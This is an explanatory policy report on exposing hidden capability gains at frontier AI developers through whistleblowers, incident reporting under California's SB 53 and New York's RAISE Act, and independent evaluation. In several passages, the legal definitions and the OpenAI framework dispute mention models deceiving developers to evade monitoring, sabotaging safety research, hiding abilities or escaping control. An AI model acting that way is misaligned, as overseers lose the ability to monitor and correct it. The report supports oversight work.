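# Exposing hidden capability gains at AI companies through whistleblowers, incident reports and independent evaluation

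## What an undisclosed capability gain is, and who could reveal it

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies often have a stronger model than the ones they sell. A capability gain is a rise in what a company's best model can do, whether or not the company releases that model. The gain is undisclosed while people inside the company know of it but the regulators or members of the public who would act on it do not. Three tools might shorten that period: legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports, and evaluation by people who do not work for the developer. Other industries have long used all three to expose misconduct and accidents. Capability gains differ from both because a model can become much stronger without anyone breaking a rule or coming to harm.

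### From training to release

A model acquires its abilities in training. The developer saves and tests successive versions, so researchers can see a gain before training ends. Staff then start using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. If the company wants to sell the model, it adds safeguards, often gives a few customers early access, and then opens it to everyone.

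In practice the stages overlap. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company used a model still in training to run thousands of AI agents on mathematics, and switched them to a further trained version partway through. Some models never reach the last stage. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

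Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Earlier work, including the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), focused on systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does work shaping the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. This can include models that are also on sale. The broader definition is more useful here because a company can use a public model internally in ways that nobody outside sees.

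The release gap is the distance between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in ability or time. A well-documented case is "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. The size of its lead depends on the measure, as two of Anthropic's own figures, highlighted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), show. On a test of whether a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the top of Anthropic's range. On a general capability index it led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, which Mowshowitz suspects is an underestimate. A company could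 therefore play down a gain without saying anything false by quoting only the index.

### Mathematical proofs as public signs

Mathematics has given outsiders some of the plainest evidence of release gaps. Earlier in 2026 eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's chief scientist first claimed that an unreleased model had solved six, then said it had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. In August an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that concerns the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical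 capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

In September OpenAI announced that its agents had used a model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that his work also relied on an unreleased model, a version of Claude.

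Proofs are unusually good evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results both came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But a proof is a poor measure of how big the gap is. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, one of its researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars, so some of the achievement is due to spending. The article also reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just settled several closely related problems with a variety of AI models.

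Disclosure is also selective, because a famous proof brings a company prestige while a new ability to break into computers raises awkward questions. Anthropic did announce a leap in hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview before general release, but leaked draft web pages, described in eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*, had already revealed the model's existence.

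### Four cases of disclosure

OpenAI began training its Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and announced it publicly on September 8, only 11 days later. The company had started work on the problem after hearing a rumour of a rival result, so competition probably helped prompt the disclosure.

**Some gains are announced late.** Alpöge found the Riemann proof on a Sunday night and messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask about "my ability to announce". The proof came out that Friday, the day after the company's stock market debut, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Five days is a trivial delay, but the timing suggests that commercial plans can affect when the public hears. Anthropic took longer to disclose Model 2. It did so on August 14 in a report covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic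 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so staff had probably been using the model for at least a month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, commits Anthropic to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The 30 days begin only once the company makes that determination. The commitment covers only two kinds of risk, automated research and models that act against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings, so a jump in hacking skill alone would not trigger it.

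**A company may tell only a regulator about a capability gain.** California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose. An official could therefore receive a correct summary of risk and still not learn how capable the model is.

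A **deliberately hidden** gain is one the company conceals from all outsiders, for instance by leaving it out of a required summary or reporting a weaker model's scores. Successful concealment leaves no public record, so nobody can count these cases.

A capability gain is covert only if the company hides it deliberately, but a hospital's security team that learns of a new hacking ability a month late is just as unprepared if the company was merely slow to disclose it. Companies can also have good reasons to delay. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure may reveal research plans to competitors or push them to speed up their own internal work. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail confidentially to regulators and trusted third parties.

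### Why a hidden gain matters

The largest worry is that a company will use the stronger model to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment comes before release, so choices that no outsider can examine determine which products appear later, and when. The use of AI to build AI has already begun. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

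Anthropic's policy uses a doubled rate of progress as one test of whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is much harder to reach than doubling what each researcher gets done. Anthropic's staff reported that their own productivity rose fourfold on average with Mythos Preview, but the company still put the overall speed-up below twofold. An outsider given only one of these two figures would get a misleading idea of the gain.

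A secret gain in hacking ability is a more immediate problem, because people who maintain software cannot prepare for a model they have not heard of. Even an unreleased model can affect people outside the company. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. A secret gain could also concentrate power in the few people who control the model. To address this risk, Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on highly capable models that even a company's chief executive must follow, though Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

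Some legal duties begin when a developer "deploys" a model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the boundary between regulated deployment and exempt research is blurred. A company could use its strongest system every day, call the work research, and not have to report it to anyone.

### Who knows what

The people who know the most about a model's capability gain are often the least free to talk about it.

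| Who | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the developer | Test results and daily experience of the model, often from training onwards | Freedom to publish |
| Executives and directors | Risk assessments, release plans, the reasons for a delay | A commercial reason to reveal a gain early |
| Cloud suppliers | How much computing power the developer rents, and when | What the resulting model can do |
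| Victims of an accident | Damage and traces in their own systems | Which model was responsible |
| Outside evaluators | Models and documents that the developer shares | Sight of anything the developer keeps back |
| Regulators | Incident reports and confidential summaries | A way to check them against the model |

Even the researchers may have no single number that shows a gain. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In August the company wrote that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Someone who wanted to expose a gain might then have little evidence beyond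 colleagues' impressions.

However, the group of insiders can be fairly large. Anthropic's policy commits it to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if the public version left out something important.

### The three tools

A working group convened at the request of California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report names whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation among the key instruments for making AI companies more transparent. It also recommends a system for reporting harm that AI causes in use.

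A whistleblower chooses to speak and can reveal almost anything they know, including that executives hid a gain on purpose, which a test score cannot show. The law can make speaking less risky through protected disclosure, meaning a report for which an employer may not punish the employee. Companies can also set up their own channels. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But its internal channel is for breaches of the policy, and a large capability gain may not breach it.

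An incident report requires an event, such as a break-in or a loss of control over a model. The report may also reveal a capability, for example if a model gets into a system that its developer thought was beyond it. But if a stronger model works smoothly, no one files a report. Bommasani and colleagues had in mind monitoring AI after deployment, when it harms people who can complain. Inside a company, the only witnesses may be the staff who would have to file the report.

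Independent evaluation begins when a developer grants access or a law requires it to. Of the three tools, only evaluation measures capability directly. The result depends on which model the evaluators get and on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out its best performance. Outside testers can also do valuable work without learning how strong a model is. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, but his work did not reveal any new model capability. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The company's own officers or governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. The trust that helps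 to oversee Anthropic can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the report that disclosed Model 2.

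## How the risk of exposure changes a developer's choice

Whether a developer discloses a capability gain depends partly on what it expects to happen if it keeps quiet. Economists usually analyse such choices with Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which a rational offender compares the profit from an offence with the likely punishment. *Why Whistleblowing Works* (Kohn, 2024) extends the theory to white-collar crime and treats whistleblowing as a rational economic activity. A company can make the same comparison when deciding whether to hide a capability gain, even though hiding one is often not an offence.

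### The deterrence model

Call the company's gain from silence B. It might be a longer lead over competitors, or time to use the model before regulators ask questions. Call the loss from exposure L, which includes fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The detection probability P is the chance that someone exposes the gain while the company still wants it secret. Concealment then costs P × L on average, and a company that cares only about the expected result will conceal when

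B > P × L

Deterrence therefore requires P to be greater than B ÷ L. If L is smaller than B, no detection probability is high enough, because the developer would be better off staying silent even if exposure were certain.

Whistleblowers, incident reports and independent evaluation can each raise P. Suppose that n insiders know about the gain and that each has a probability q of reporting it within a year. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − q. If they all decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one of them reports is

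1 − (1 − q)^n

Different channels combine in the same way. The gain stays hidden only if every channel fails, so the probability of exposure, P, is 1 minus the product of the channels' chances of failure.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. Suppose 200 people know about a gain and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 33%. If incident reports have a 10% chance of exposing the gain and independent evaluation has a 20% chance, the probability that at least one of the three channels exposes it is P = 1 − (0.67 × 0.90 × 0.80), or about 52%. If the company gains B = 100 by concealing and loses L = 150 if exposed, its expected loss is 78. This is less than the gain, so it conceals.

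| Case | Insider channel | P | P × L | Choice when B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 52% | 78 | Conceal |
| q doubles to 0.4% | 55% | 68% | 102 | Disclose |
| q doubles, but n halves to 100 | 33% | 52% | 78 | Conceal |
| q doubles, but secrecy need last only three months | 18% | 25% | 37 | Conceal |

Doubling q is just enough to change the company's mind, and the company can cancel the effect by telling half as many people.

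The three-month case assumes that the risk of exposure is spread evenly through the year and that the company still gets the full benefit of 100. L would then have to exceed 400 to deter the company. If the benefit also built up evenly, three months of secrecy would be worth only 25 against an expected loss of 37, and the company would disclose. So the risk of exposure fails to deter a short period of secrecy when most of the benefit comes early, as it might for a developer that needs the model only long enough to train its successor.

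### How realistic the numbers are

Two hundred insiders is a plausible figure, since Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors whom developers named for several older models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Not all of them would have known how strong the finished model was.

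The value of q is much harder to defend. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same formula for leaks and estimated the yearly chance per person from three exposed secrets: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and bad forensic science at the FBI. The estimates ran from about 4 to 245 in a million. Even the highest is about an eighth of the 0.2% in the example. With 200 insiders, that highest estimate gives a 5% chance of a report, and P drops to 31%, barely above the 28% from the other two channels alone.

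Grimes deliberately set these estimates low. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. But his sample contains only secrets that came out, which biases the estimates in the other direction. Nobody can say which bias is larger. *Additional research for Plan A* likewise reports "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions within its team, which has tried to model covert AI projects.

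The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, which colleagues in one company rarely do. Suppose nobody would ever report at nine companies out of ten, and each insider at the tenth has a 2% chance of reporting. The average q is still 0.2%, but the insider channel succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 33%. The channels can also depend on each other. A tip may prompt an evaluation, which makes exposure more likely, but a company that keeps its best model from evaluators probably keeps it from most of its staff as well.

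People may also hold back because they expect someone else to act. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which one player divides a pot of money and only some of the others know its size. When the pot was small, these insiders could earn more by saying so, because uninformed players might otherwise reject a low offer as unfair. When it was large, they had only altruistic reasons to speak. An earlier version of the study (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016) reports that insiders with purely altruistic motives often left it to others to speak, while those with money at stake did not.

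That is a bad sign for AI, where most insiders would have no financial reason to reveal a gain. But a larger group can still be better overall. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* reports an experiment in which people in larger groups were less likely to help and waited longer, yet the person in need got help sooner. Telling more employees about a gain probably raises the chance of exposure, but by less than the formula implies.

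The loss, L, may be the weakest part of the example. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. Most of the loss would have to come from customers, investors or courts, and they may not care much that a company was slow to announce a better model.

### How companies might respond

A company that fears exposure does not have to choose between disclosing a gain and accepting the risk. It can also lower P.

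The simplest way to lower the risk of exposure is to tell fewer people. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could confine a secret to a small group of well-vetted and closely watched staff. Automation could shrink the group even if nobody plans to hide anything, since AI systems already do much of the work that engineers used to do. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would know they had done so.

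A smaller group also makes each member easier to identify, so cutting n can reduce q as well. Confidential reporting does not solve this problem, as Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*. If an auditor arrives soon after a report and only five people knew about the issue, the company has five suspects. Richter and Kusner propose choosing whom to audit partly at random, so that an audit no longer proves that someone filed a report. They measure the protection by a number δ, where seeing the record of audits adds at most δ ÷ 2 to anyone's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report.

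This protection makes it harder to pick the right company to audit. One simple method is to pick a company at random some of the time and otherwise audit the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this method's probability of picking the right company can never exceed chance by more than δ. With five companies and δ = 0.1, the auditor would pick the right one at most 30% of the time, against 20% by chance. They get better results by adding random noise to a running count of reports and using the noisy totals to choose. But that works well only once one company has clearly more reports than the others, and a hidden capability gain might produce only one report.

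Companies can also test less. If a developer never measures how well its new model breaks into computers, its staff have no score to leak, and it can leave the skill out of its reports to the government without lying. Testing less would also hurt the developer, which needs tests to improve its models and to protect itself, but it could still skip the tests most likely to cause trouble.

Writing less down can also hinder a company's own research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could enforce a hypothetical international ban on some AI research. He notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail for investigators. He also cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide,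 which is too little to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. A company could therefore hide a promising method more easily than a new frontier model.

Scher also proposes that companies periodically submit statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions, saying that no banned research is under way. A similar statement about capability gains would make concealment harder, because several people would have to sign something false.

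A company can also try to make its employees less likely to expose it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that those granting more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 companies, and those that no insider exposed had granted 78% more options than those exposed by whistleblowers. In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial". Even so, employees who hold stock or options have a financial reason to stay silent, and AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) argues that a company can also avoid hiring likely whistleblowers, even if they would be more productive.

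### What economists find about rewards and motives

Governments can try to raise q by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that their information leads to. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) models how large such a reward should be. It should be higher when a violator gains a lot relative to the penalty, when the whistleblower has more to lose by speaking up, and when a true report is more likely to fail. A young employee of a start-up might need a larger reward than someone about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the young employee has more future work to lose.

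Beri and Baker (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. Insiders at leading developers may be giving up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry, so Beri and Baker favour giving whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are very large. They conclude from Givati's work that the best reward rises with what the whistleblower stands to lose. But Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, found a nonmonotonic relationship, in which a greater loss stops calling for a higher reward at some point. A percentage is also worth little if the penalty is small. Under SB 53's cap, even 30% would be at most $300,000 per violation, and if hiding the gain broke no law, there would be no penalty to share.

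False reports also weaken deterrence, because they can get an honest company punished. If the probability of this is f, a company that is honest still expects to lose f × L, so a company conceals when B > (P − f) × L. In the example with the doubled q, an f of 5% reduces the deterrent from 102 to 94, and the company conceals again. Givati therefore concludes, counter-intuitively, that a greater risk of successful false reports calls for a larger reward, because a larger reward encourages true reports even more than false ones. In his 2016 paper, though, the best reward does not always rise with this risk.

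Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, say that false reports have not been a major problem for several American whistleblower programmes. They argue that rewards need to be combined with penalties for fraudulent reports and courts that can tell true reports from false ones. Courts would find that hard with capability gains, which even a developer's own researchers may struggle to measure. A court can check a company's accounts against its bank records, but it has no equally reliable way to determine how good a model is at research.

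The right policy also depends on why people speak up. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines several psychological theories of whistleblowers' motives and finds that each implies a different policy. In general, the best policy sets penalties below the maximum and leaves some complaints unpursued, even when pursuing them costs nothing.

Most known whistleblowers seem to have acted at least partly on conscience. Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 26 of their 30 cases, though they drew the cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Some economists worry that money drives out such motives, and Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting. Grimm and colleagues' findings suggest that a reward could at least stop insiders from waiting for each other to report.

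Another drawback of large rewards for going to the authorities is that employees may skip their company's own reporting system, according to *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, although the threat of an outside report gives the company a reason to take internal ones seriously. Internal reporting matters less for a capability gain, because senior managers usually know about it already.

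### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues apply the principle of independent channels to international agreements on AI, proposing six layers of verification aimed at projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do, network taps that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

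If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems. The three layers that rely on people would give a 66% chance under the same assumptions, but a company could weaken all three at once by confining its secret to a few loyal employees. Once the technical layers worked, they would strengthen the other three, because a company would need more accomplices to tamper with chips or build a hidden data centre.

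Under the whistleblower programme, companies would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant. There, employees could check the company's confidential declarations against their own knowledge. Someone who had never heard of a secret project might still notice that the declared use of computing power was wrong.

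This system would help expose hidden capability gains mainly by establishing which models a developer has trained and used. Inspectors could then test the strongest model, not just the ones the developer chose to show them. They would still have to decide which tests to run and what level of ability should cause concern, questions that Baker and colleagues leave to others.

### The case against disclosure

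B, the company's gain from secrecy, may partly benefit everyone else too. Because some secrets are worth keeping, a policy that raises P, the probability of exposure, as high as possible could do harm.

The most familiar objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. A developer that has spent heavily on a new training method may lose its advantage if it has to explain why its model improved. But trade secret law can also protect a company that hides something dangerous. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says trade secrecy and copyright may obstruct disclosure and suggests whistleblowing as a way around them.

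Security is a stronger objection, since a leak cannot be undone. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, estimate that better algorithms have roughly tripled effective computing power each year. They warn that theft or leakage of these ideas could save adversaries years of work. A company can keep a model on a guarded server, but an idea can leak in a conversation. A whistleblower trying only to show that a model was dangerous might also reveal how to build it.

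Disclosure can also make rivals work faster. OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumour showed that a competitor can learn that something is possible without knowing how the model works. If every announced gain led other developers to hurry, disclosure might make the public less safe even as it kept them better informed.

False alarms take up time and can damage innocent companies. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. An AI office would get fewer tips, but it would need scarce experts to judge them. In a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting, protecting whistleblowers can also lead employees to put in less effort. If managers already tend to approve projects, that loss can outweigh the value of the information, and the best policy may be to ban whistleblowing. This result applies poorly to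 hidden capability gains, because their main risks fall on people outside the company.

Confidential reporting answers some of these objections. Officials can learn that a model has become much better at hacking without learning how the developer trained it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose, excluding copies of models, data or code. Bommasani and colleagues likewise say that clear reporting procedures can serve accountability while protecting trade secrets and security.

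Confidentiality can also improve deterrence, because a company that can tell a regulator without telling its rivals has less to gain from silence. If confidentiality cut that gain, B, from 100 to 70, the original detection probability of 52% would be enough without any more whistleblowers, because the expected loss of 78 would be larger than the gain. But if the company expected exposure to be confidential too, it would expect to lose fewer customers and investors, so L would also fall. A confidential report also does not help a hospital prepare for a new hacking ability unless the regulator passes on a warning.

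## What developers must report about incidents and internal use

California requires frontier developers to report confidentially to the state on serious incidents and on the catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. None of the three states requires a company to report simply that its best model has become much stronger. An official might still learn of a capability gain from a risk report, but that depends largely on what the company chose to assess.

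### Which companies and models SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by training in stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, which may be long before anyone can buy it.

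A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must send the state summaries of internal risk, and only large ones can be fined under the act. A start-up with a very strong model but little revenue would not have to send these summaries.

The threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms triple effective computing power each year, as the RAND researchers estimate, then a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. The largest developers will probably stay above the threshold because they use such savings to train stronger models, but a smaller model that is very good at AI research could fall below it. California's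 Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

### What counts as an incident

In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The definition of a critical safety incident, however, depends mostly on harm. It has four parts:

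- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

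"Catastrophic risk" is also narrower than it sounds. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

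These definitions leave out some alarming events. If thieves copied the weights of the world's strongest model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. It also would not have to report a model that escaped its control and did $10 million of damage to other companies' computers, unless the model had deceived its developer in the way the act describes.

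Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. A report under it might reveal a lot about a model's abilities, since a model that fools its monitors is probably capable. But the company has to notice the deception and judge that it shows a materially higher risk. A model that became twice as good at research without deceiving anyone would not trigger the clause.

### Deadlines, fines and secrecy

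A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The act does not require the form to cover how capable the model is.

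Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine.

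Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may struggle to give much detail without identifying the developer involved.

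### The internal-use risk summary

The internal-use risk summary is the part of SB 53 most likely to reveal a hidden gain. It covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from a large developer's own use of its frontier models. The developer sends it to the Office of Emergency Services every three months by default, but can set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, without needing its agreement. The act does not define "reasonable", so a company could report every six months, and the state would have to argue that this was too slow.

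A company could train a model, use it to build a better one and stop using it within the three months between summaries. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within 11 days of starting to train the model.

The summary also need not contain much. The act has no list of required contents, so a developer does not have to

- name the model or say when training ended;
- give any test scores, or compare the model with the ones on sale;
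- say how much computing power or staff time goes into using it;
- estimate how much it speeds up research.

The word "any" also limits the clause to assessments the company has made, and the company largely decides what to assess. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, but it chooses the methods and thresholds. If it concludes that a model that speeds up research adds no catastrophic risk, it can truthfully report that in one sentence.

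SB 53 does limit what a company can leave out, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would break the law if it told the state that its internal models were no more dangerous than its public ones when its own tests showed otherwise. But the act gives the office no power to inspect or test a model, so officials would probably need an insider to tell them that the statement was false.

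### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. The first prominent attempt came a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026.

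OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. It argued that this would be illegal because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework.

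OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

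The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company should have settled what its own rule meant before releasing a model the rule might cover. The dispute also depended on how capable the model was, and OpenAI was the main judge of that. A framework with precise thresholds gives outsiders more to enforce, so the threat of a fine may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

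The same method would rarely work for a model that stays inside the company. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had released the model, announced its risk category and published a safety report. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. For an unreleased model, an outsider would have the framework but no public facts to compare it with.

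### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, so their laws have the same basic gap. The three states' laws differ in how quickly developers must report and in how much power officials have to ask for more information.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so putting off a formal finding does not extend the deadline.

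The RAISE Act is also stricter about internal-use summaries. Developers must submit them every three months unless the office agrees to a developer's request for a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing reports mentions only reports of incidents and reports from employees. New York's annual reports, due from 2028, can also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could tell the public, in general terms, that developers were using unusually strong models internally.

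The office's most useful power may be rulemaking. It can consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to ask for test scores or estimates of research speed without waiting for the legislature, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, so a company could argue that a model it uses only at its California headquarters isn't covered.

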